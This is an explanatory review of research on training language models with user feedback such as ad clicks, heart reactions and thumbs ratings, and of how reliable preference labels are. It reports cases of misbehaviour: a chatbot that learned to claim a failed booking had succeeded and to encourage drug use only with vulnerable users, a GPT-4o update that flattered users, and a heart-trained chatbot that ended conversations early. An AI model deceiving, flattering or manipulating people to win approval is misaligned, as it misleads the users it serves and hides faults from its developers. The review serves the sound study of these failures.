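Text Generation, a feature of Meta's advertising tool, uses a language model to suggest variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser picks up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that do best. The first model behind the feature, released in November 2023, was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned to imitate rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

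Their data came from an older feature that let advertisers enter several texts of their own for one ad. The versions shared an image, title and target audience and differed only in the body text. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. From these they made about 7 million preference pairs, treating the text with the higher click rate as the chosen one, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs.

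They also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because much of the variation in click rates is unrelated to wording. Suppose a restaurant's two texts have click rates of 4.0% and 4.4%, and an estate agent's have 1.0% and 1.2%. A model that predicts rates can reduce its error most by learning that ads for food get more clicks than ads for houses, which doesn't help the estate agent choose a text. Within a pair, the business, image and target audience are the same, so their effects cancel, much as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO.

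The pairs were still noisy. With 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% would get a higher observed rate than one with 3.1% only about 64% of the time. The delivery system also controlled how often each version was shown, so the comparisons were not randomised. The finished reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of new pairs, only slightly better than random guessing. But noise in the labels must explain some of the errors, and even a small advantage adds up over millions of views.

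AdLlama then learned through PPO to write high-scoring ads. Because its ads tended to get longer and longer, the team subtracted a small penalty per token from the reward. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, adding 20 tokens would be worthwhile only if it raised the reward by more than 0.2.

The reward rose reliably during training, but after a certain point the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, a clear case of overoptimization. Jiang and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the model. They chose it using a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human preference labels, so training on clicks still required some human opinions.

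### Ten weeks with 34,849 advertisers

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions. The results cover all the ads they created in that period to get a response, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The test therefore measures the effect of access to AdLlama, and the effect on ads containing its text may have been larger.

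After adjustment for each advertiser's earlier click rate and other characteristics, click rates rose by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views (p = 0.0296). The 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a difference of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9, versus 16.8), although they created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers were more willing to use the suggestions. The extra variations also make the click result harder to interpret, because the delivery system had more versions to choose from, and the best of five texts tends to be better than the best of four even if all of them are equally good on average. Some of the 6.7% may therefore come from the number of texts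 rather than their appeal.

The control model was trained only to imitate curated examples, so the two groups' models differed in both their data and their training method. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on clicks improved on imitation, but not that clicks are better than general preferences, because no group received a model trained by reinforcement learning on people's opinions of ads. The click labels matched the target task and recorded observed results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either property.

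### From clicks to purchases

Most advertisers want sales more than clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a clear signal. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, a text with 2,000 views and 60 clicks produces about one sale, and comparing two such texts by sales is little better than guessing.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese search company Baidu, dealt with this in *RELATE* by predicting conversions, meaning actions the advertiser wants, such as a sale. They fitted a model to estimate how often a view of an ad leads to a click and then a conversion. This gives every new text an estimate, even though few texts have produced a conversion. The team used the estimate as one of several rewards. In a live test, conversions per view rose by 9.19% compared with Baidu's older model. A model fine-tuned on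 selected ads, many of them with high click rates, raised them by 5.25%.

Their training experiments show why they needed the other rewards. Semantic quality in the table covers correctness, relevance and the avoidance of misleading claims.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| Length, format and conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
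| All rewards | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the ads became less accurate or relevant and much more repetitive. The full set of rewards fixed both problems but eliminated more than half of the predicted conversions. The live results are for the full system, so it is unclear how many of the extra predicted conversions would have happened.

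Predicted clicks can also barely change when ads become more truthful, which gives a developer who looks only at clicks little reason to prefer the more truthful version. In *INTERACTOR*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained another Baidu model to write ad descriptions, with rewards for predicted clicks, useful background knowledge and agreement with the advertiser's web page. They compared two versions with the same kinds of reward, one of which could revise its draft after detailed criticism. Revision raised the score for faithfulness to the web page from 0.726 to 0.872, but the predicted click rate rose only from 12.3% to 12.4%.

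Training on clicks can still coincide with more sales. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, and learns partly from click-based rewards. In a 30-day test, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.31%, and the share of users who returned within a week also rose. The click reward is only one part of the system, so we can't attribute the whole gain to it. A separate ten-day test isolated the effect of daily retraining on fresh clicks and found that it raised the click rate.

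### Training on Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Unlike a click on an ad, a heart is an immediate rating, but it comes from the person who asked the question instead of a paid annotator. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on these hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

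In a comparison of hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, hearts had the strongest positive link to users coming back. If the share of messages with a heart on someone's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return.

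About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a small Llama model to predict whether a message would get one. The resulting reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

Each example was a single reply, with no second reply to the same message for comparison. To check whether this mattered, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on these single answers. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on complete pairs. This test is easier than the real problem because every prompt was equally likely to contribute a chosen or a rejected answer, so the label couldn't be predicted from the prompt alone. But a user who has just said thank you may be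 likely to give a heart whatever the chatbot replies. Some of the accuracy of the reward model trained on hearts may come from recognising such moments, which doesn't help it choose between two replies.

The reward model was nevertheless good at comparing whole chatbots. The team scored ten earlier versions, none of them optimised for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had observed in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful for deciding which version to release. A high correlation across these versions doesn't guarantee that the scores remain accurate once a model is trained to maximise them.

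### Three weights on the same reward

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), based on annotators' judgements. They differed only in the weight on predicted heart reactions. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

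| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to provocative prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Out of a million messages, the baseline got about 1,000 hearts and the version with the highest weight got about 1,280. The significance tests treat every message as independent, but one user may send many, so the evidence for the smaller gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. The larger gain is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

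The paper describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages have no clear meaning because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret, and they show a moderate loss. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the reward model's scores would imply that annotators prefer the baseline's answer 52% of the time over the version with a weight of 0.1, and 56% of the time over the one with 0.3.

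Training on heart reactions mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Its replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone or style.

The team chose hearts because they correlated with users returning, but training on them also taught the chatbot to end conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In one example, a user greeted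 the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting.

This experiment isolates the effect of adding users' reactions to annotators' judgements. It doesn't show what would happen if reactions replaced those judgements, because every version had both helpfulness and safety rewards. The training aimed to increase the number of hearts, which was also the main live measure, so the 28% increase shows that the training worked as intended but doesn't show that users got better answers.

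### Annotators who judge for engagement

Another team at Meta relied mainly on annotators even though its goal was to change users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only two of these predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

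Meta compared eight of the models with a baseline in seven-day randomised tests, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Annotators can evidently predict what keeps people chatting if they judge conversations from the target task and answer a question specific to that task, rather than give generic preferences. Each new model also included other changes, such as new training data, so the tests can't isolate the effect of the annotators' choices.

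User behaviour alone can work as a reward when engagement is the only goal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used labels from user interactions to train a reward model for the Chai chatbot app. They used the model to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them, without retraining the chatbot. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. These figures don't show whether the longer conversations were good for users.

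### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this happened.

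The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Meta's experiment with hearts also added a user signal to existing rewards, and there too, giving that signal more weight came at the expense of the other rewards.

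OpenAI's tests before the release failed to prevent the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small randomised trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because OpenAI's trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model learns to win approval by agreeing with people, the fault will appear as an improvement in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial would have made the result more precise without correcting this error.

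This episode is weaker evidence about thumbs data than a controlled experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames its focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch advice that people come to regret, but it would miss flattery that they continue to enjoy.

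### Learning which users to manipulate

Researchers had warned of more serious harm before the GPT-4o update. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used other language models to simulate users, because testing harmful advice on real people would have been unethical. They repeatedly collected positive and negative ratings of a small Llama model's replies and trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

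In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.

Most real users would not reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when it was only 2%, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. To see why so few users are enough, suppose that ordinary users rate honest advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, while vulnerable users do the reverse. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 0.96, while one that gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable 2%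 gets 1.00. Targeting the 2% doesn't lower the other users' ratings, so the developer would see little warning in the average.

This problem affects annotators' judgements less because the model usually has no information about the annotator, whereas a user's conversation and stored history contain many clues about what will please that user.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in general safety data, including HH-RLHF, did little even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Filtering out examples that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking scenario it led the chatbot to replace lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip, such as questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models.

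Williams and colleagues built the vulnerability into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. The finding about the 2% of users who were vulnerable is the most likely to apply to real products, because it requires only that a few such users exist and that the model can identify them.

### Benefit, approval and attention

Hearts and thumbs-up ratings measure approval, while clicks, viewing time and return visits measure attention. A signal of benefit has to measure whether people got what they came for, and it should be hard for the model to improve it just by changing what they believe or how long they stay. A purchase is therefore good evidence that the seller benefited but weaker evidence that the buyer did, since buyers in the simulated shop regretted televisions they had bought.

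Training on a signal tends to increase what that signal measures. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests of a system that recommends videos, rather than writing text, on the app Kuaishou. A reward that combined several goals raised comments by 15.5% and likes by 6.6% compared with the previous system. A reward based mainly on viewing time raised comments by only 0.9% and likes by only 2.4%, but did slightly better on total time in the app.

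The difference matters more in mental health, where a chatbot can keep people coming back without helping them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Ash, a mental health support chatbot, using predictions of what users would do next. In simulations, rewarding the chatbot only for users' agreement raised the predicted chance of their returning by 1.03 percentage points, compared with 0.78 points for rewarding predicted returns directly. Signs of distress also fell, but the simulated users were writing shorter messages, and the team concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

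Zhu and colleagues therefore combined 26 signals, including whether users gained an insight or committed to a change, and trained the chatbot with DPO on the resulting preferences. In a live test, significantly more users came back, and signs of progress in conversations also improved. The team didn't use a standard depression questionnaire as the main outcome because completing it is a burden and many people drop out. People who use Ash more also improve more on the questionnaire, but this may be because people who are getting better are more willing to keep using it.

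A separate check can stop a developer from releasing a model that gains attention through unsafe or sycophantic behaviour. *SAGE* (2026) compares chatbot prompts by how many users return the next day, and rejects any prompt that reduces safety or increases sycophancy. One prompt that asked for brevity had acceptable retention but led to about five times as much sycophancy as the current version, so the team excluded it.

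Customer support offers a more direct measure of benefit, because people whose problem remains unsolved often get in touch again. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent whose rewards came from claims in human operators' answers instead of customers' reactions. In an eight-day randomised test, the agent handled 80.8% of cases without an operator, compared with 63.3% for an older bot. Making operators harder to reach could also raise that share, but repeat contact within 48 hours was lower with the new agent, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%. Some customers may have simply given up, so the team also had experts review conversations. The experts found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's.

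## Measurements of how reliable the labels are

Random errors in labels largely cancel out as a developer collects more labels, but systematic errors push labels in one direction however many are collected. Patients who guess on a quiz produce random errors, because some guesses are lucky and others unlucky. A customer who gives up on a support chatbot produces a systematic error, because they leave the same record as a customer whose problem was solved. Outcome signals tend to have a lot of random error, while opinions can be much more consistent and still be systematically wrong.

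### How many readers a label needs

Assume that readers of text A truly understand 5 percentage points more than readers of text B, and that individual quiz scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. These numbers are invented for illustration. If $n$ people read each text, the measured difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$25\sqrt{2/n}$$

With 10 readers per text, the standard error of the difference between the two average ratings is 11.2 points, more than twice the true difference, and B gets the higher average by luck about 33% of the time. With 100 readers per text, the standard error is 3.5 points, and this happens about 8% of the time.

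To see what such mistakes cost in training, suppose that clearer texts tend to define their terms. Score each pair +1 if the label favours the text with more definitions and −1 if it favours the other. Say that these scores average $s$ when every label is correct. If chance flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the average becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon(-s) = (1-2\varepsilon)s$$

The signal shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size, while the scatter of individual scores stays about the same. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to learn as well as from perfectly reliable labels. The last two columns below show how many pairs it takes to match one pair with a perfectly reliable label.

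| Readers per text | Wrong labels | Signal left | Pairs needed | Total readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.11 | 79 | 158 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.35 | 8.4 | 168 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.84 | 1.4 | 282 |

The dataset with a third of its labels wrong is cheaper, because it needs about 40% fewer readers for the same amount of learning. It needs six times as many pairs of texts, but a language model can write those for almost nothing. Using a single reader saves little more, and on a short quiz many of those comparisons would be ties. So a developer who wants to train on comprehension doesn't have to pay for 100 quizzes on every pair. Many readers are still necessary when a single comparison matters, such as when a hospital is deciding which of two leaflets to print.

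The calculation assumes that every pair has the same true gap. In practice, chance flips the labels of close pairs more often than those of clear ones, and mistakes about close pairs do less harm.

### When more readers make the label worse

Now suppose that the developer asks for ratings instead of giving a quiz, and that B is more fluent. Assume that the ratings have the same averages and spread as the quiz scores, except that fluency adds 8 points to B's. B then leads by 3 points on average, even though people understand A better. B gets the higher average rating 61% of the time with 10 readers per text, 80% with 100 readers, and 99.6% with 1,000.

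When more than half of the labels are wrong, $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative, and more pairs of this kind train the model in the wrong direction. A developer who checked only whether a second group of readers gave the same answer would see reliability keep improving as the number of readers rose to 1,000.

The bias does harm only when the more fluent text is not also the clearer one. If fluent text is usually clearer, the ratings are still useful on average, as the weak positive link between ratings and comprehension in the reader studies suggests. But a model in training can learn to write text that is more fluent without being clearer.

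### What agreement between judges can measure

Nobody knows the true error rate of a real preference dataset, so researchers usually measure how often two judges agree. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that two judges each pick the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 2a - 1$$

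An agreement rate $a$ therefore implies that training needs about $1/(2a-1)$ times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers implies an error rate of about 24% for each group and 3.8 times as many pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports more than 80% agreement between human evaluators of general chat answers, which implies an error rate of about 11% and 1.7 times as many pairs. The two results need not conflict, since agreement depends heavily on how different the paired answers are.

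The formula doesn't hold if the judges share a bias. Two people who both prefer longer answers will often agree even when the longer answer is worse. High agreement therefore means there is little random error, but there could still be systematic error.

### Physicians marking health advice

Measurements in medicine do not clearly show that experts agree with each other more than crowd workers do. HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' judgements on whether an answer to a health question meets a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and the judges disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

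The physicians agreed in the other 77.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. HealthBench's own evaluation, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and GPT-4.1.

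Hardly any of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences in strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgement of particular cases. That overstates the noise, because the remainder also includes real differences between answers that do and don't meet a criterion. Judging by the 22.5% disagreement rate, disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation.

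Physicians had separately classified some of the questions by their kind of uncertainty. Judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Supplying the missing context could therefore make labels more consistent, though this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

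No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate passing lapses from stable differences of opinion. Lapses may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy on two occasions gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Stable differences of opinion are much easier to see in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of potential harm.

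The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the answers rather than between the raters. The correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. Raters disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and least about answers on ADHD, although the difference was only about 0.14 of a point.

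Reliability was lowest for whether an answer made the model's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. When a colleague gave an answer a 4, the psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so averaging a 2 and a 4 from them gives a 3 that reflects neither standard.

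These figures understate the labels' reliability for preference training in one respect, because a harsher rater lowers the intraclass correlation even when the preference pairs stay the same. They also don't show how many pairs are ties, which a developer can't use. If one expert gives 92% of answers a 2, at least 85% of the pairs drawn from those ratings are ties.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger pool of annotators can resolve such disagreement. Their own data suggest a more qualified answer. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

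$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Across all factors, $r$ was 0.269. The formula gives 0.525 for three psychiatrists, which matches the reported value, and about 0.79 for ten. The average rating from a large panel would therefore be fairly reproducible. Averaging ten times as many ratings from the same three people would only reproduce their particular mix of standards, and neither average would measure whether the answers help patients.

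Detailed criteria can produce much higher agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among raters who judged answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters were not clinical experts, but they used criteria that the researchers had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. They may have agreed because the criteria had already settled questions on which clinicians differ.

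### Choosing between research proposals

For some work, experts barely agree until the difficult cases are removed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that an evaluation hadn't covered. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Four researchers worked on each question.

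The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers who discussed the same proposals separately. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they agreed on 68% of the judgements that researchers had marked as strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues credit this improvement to discussion and confidence together, but discussion alone did not help. Agreement after discussion was 49% when judgements of all confidence levels were included. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

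The final benchmark includes only judgements made with strong confidence in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels. For the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Claude Fable 5, the best language model tested, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

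If the labels and the comparison researchers are equally prone to error, 77% agreement implies that about 13% of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only about 87% on such a test. More importantly, the 77% was measured on pairs that at least one of the experts found easy. Training only on such pairs would provide cleaner labels but leave out the choices that experts find hard.

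The recorded discussions show which disagreements could be fixed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably prevent many of these mistakes. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations that only running the experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, which experimental results wouldn't resolve.

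Each of these studies compares different judges' assessments of the same texts, which provides evidence about how labels depend on who judges, but none measures task outcomes. The studies don't show whether experts are more reliable than crowd workers, because the texts and questions, as well as the judges, differ from study to study.

| Study | Judges | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers and researchers | Better of two chatbot replies | About 63% (chance: 50%) |
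| Zheng and colleagues | Human evaluators | Better of two general chat answers | Over 80% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% of cases (chance: about 65%) |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight ratings from 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Baig and colleagues, all pairs | Safety researchers | Better of two proposals | 53% (chance: 50%) |
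| Baig and colleagues, selected pairs | Safety researchers | Better of two proposals | 77% (chance: 50%) |

### Asking the same person in several ways

A person's stated preferences can also be inconsistent. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking 530 people in 52 countries for their preferences in several ways during one experiment. All of them had taken part two years earlier in PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers. Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short code for each person so that it could adapt to them.

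Each person talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned models, the original Llama model, and a Llama model whose prompt contained the person's demographic details or a summary of their preferences. They did this four times, first on any topic they chose and then, in random order, on a topic connected with their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing.

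In each round, the person sent one message to all four chatbots and picked the best reply. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes. At the end they ranked the chatbots, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The researchers also recorded which chatbot the person wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much the person wrote to each.

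| Chatbot | Picked after first reply | Rating compared with original | Weekly price compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Llama with personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Fine-tuned and personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |

The four chatbots came out in the same order on average, however people were asked, but individual answers were much less consistent. In 72.3% of cases, the chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for, and the average agreement on a favourite across the methods was 65%. Kirk and colleagues also compared the ratings and rankings that people gave in the same round, and the favourite matched only 68.8% of the time.

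Two almost identical questions produced the same favourite in about 69% of rounds, so the 72% match between ratings and prices is about as high as one could expect. Ratings, rankings and stated prices therefore seem to measure much the same preference, with considerable random error. That error averages out over 530 people, which explains why the overall order was so stable.

The chatbot that people said they preferred was the one they wrote to first, or wrote to most, only about 30% to 39% of the time. With four chatbots, picking at random would match 25% of the time.

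This result shows that a developer can't replace people's opinions with the amount they type and expect the same labels, even from the same person about the same conversation. It doesn't prove that people don't use what they say they like. The instructions told participants to talk to every chatbot enough to form an opinion, so they couldn't abandon the worst one. Someone may also write more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding them. And participants chose which chatbot to write to first after seeing only one reply from each.

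The study varies how the judge expresses a preference while keeping the text and the judge the same. Apart from what people typed, all the measures are immediate ratings or predictions, including the subscription price, which was hypothetical.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a written profile. Its average rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with the real ones. As with simulated learners, this close match on averages did not extend to individuals. GPT-4o named the same favourite as the participant only 40.1% of the time when it read that participant's actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own.

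### A bias that 530 people share

The stable averages in PRISM-X also contain an error that averaging cannot remove, because people tended to prefer longer first replies. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being picked by 1.57, and the fine-tuned models' first replies were 71 characters longer than those of the other models. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank sharply, but the personalised model kept a significant lead over the original.

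PRISM told its models to keep their answers under 50 words, to prevent raters from favouring wordier ones. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits preference labels reward, finds that PRISM's raters still favoured wordier answers, even more strongly than Arena voters did.

GPT-5.4 also scored the replies from 1 to 10 for several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (such as claiming to share the user's experiences) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. With length held constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking.

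People rewarded useful detail most, but they also rewarded flattery, and training on their ratings increased both. Personalisation doesn't remove the problem, since training on individual ratings raised the score by only 1.5 points over training on pooled ratings. This suggests that most of what the models learned was common to everyone.

### Who gives feedback in ordinary conversations

Unlike participants in an experiment, who answer every question, most chatbot users never say what they think of the chatbot. *WildReward* (2026) examines 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise.

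The amount of feedback in conversations depends on the definition of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up in 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted about nine in ten as feedback. Their definition includes rephrasing a request and asking for something that was missing, such as a label on the axis of a graph. A request like this may mean that the answer was poor, or that the user only then thought of the axis label.

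Detecting feedback automatically adds random error. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. The two researchers who labelled the same conversations agreed with each other far more often than the model agreed with them.

The more serious problem is that the people who react are not typical. In conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to praise were of lower quality than average and slightly more toxic. Many came from people trying to get the model to break its rules, who praised it when it complied. *WildReward* reports that users also complain after the model correctly refuses a sensitive request.

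A small group of users can strongly influence feedback when most users give none. If 2% of 10,000 users are trying to break the rules, and 20% of them praise the model compared with 1% of everyone else, they would supply 40 of the 138 messages of praise, or 29%. The share would still be 29% with ten million users, so the bias is systematic even though each message is sincere.

These difficulties also show up in training. Liu and colleagues found that training a model to favor answers that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints could make it worse. They also had a stronger model use the complaints to rewrite the poor answers, then trained on the rewrites. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

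### What generic labels turn out to reward

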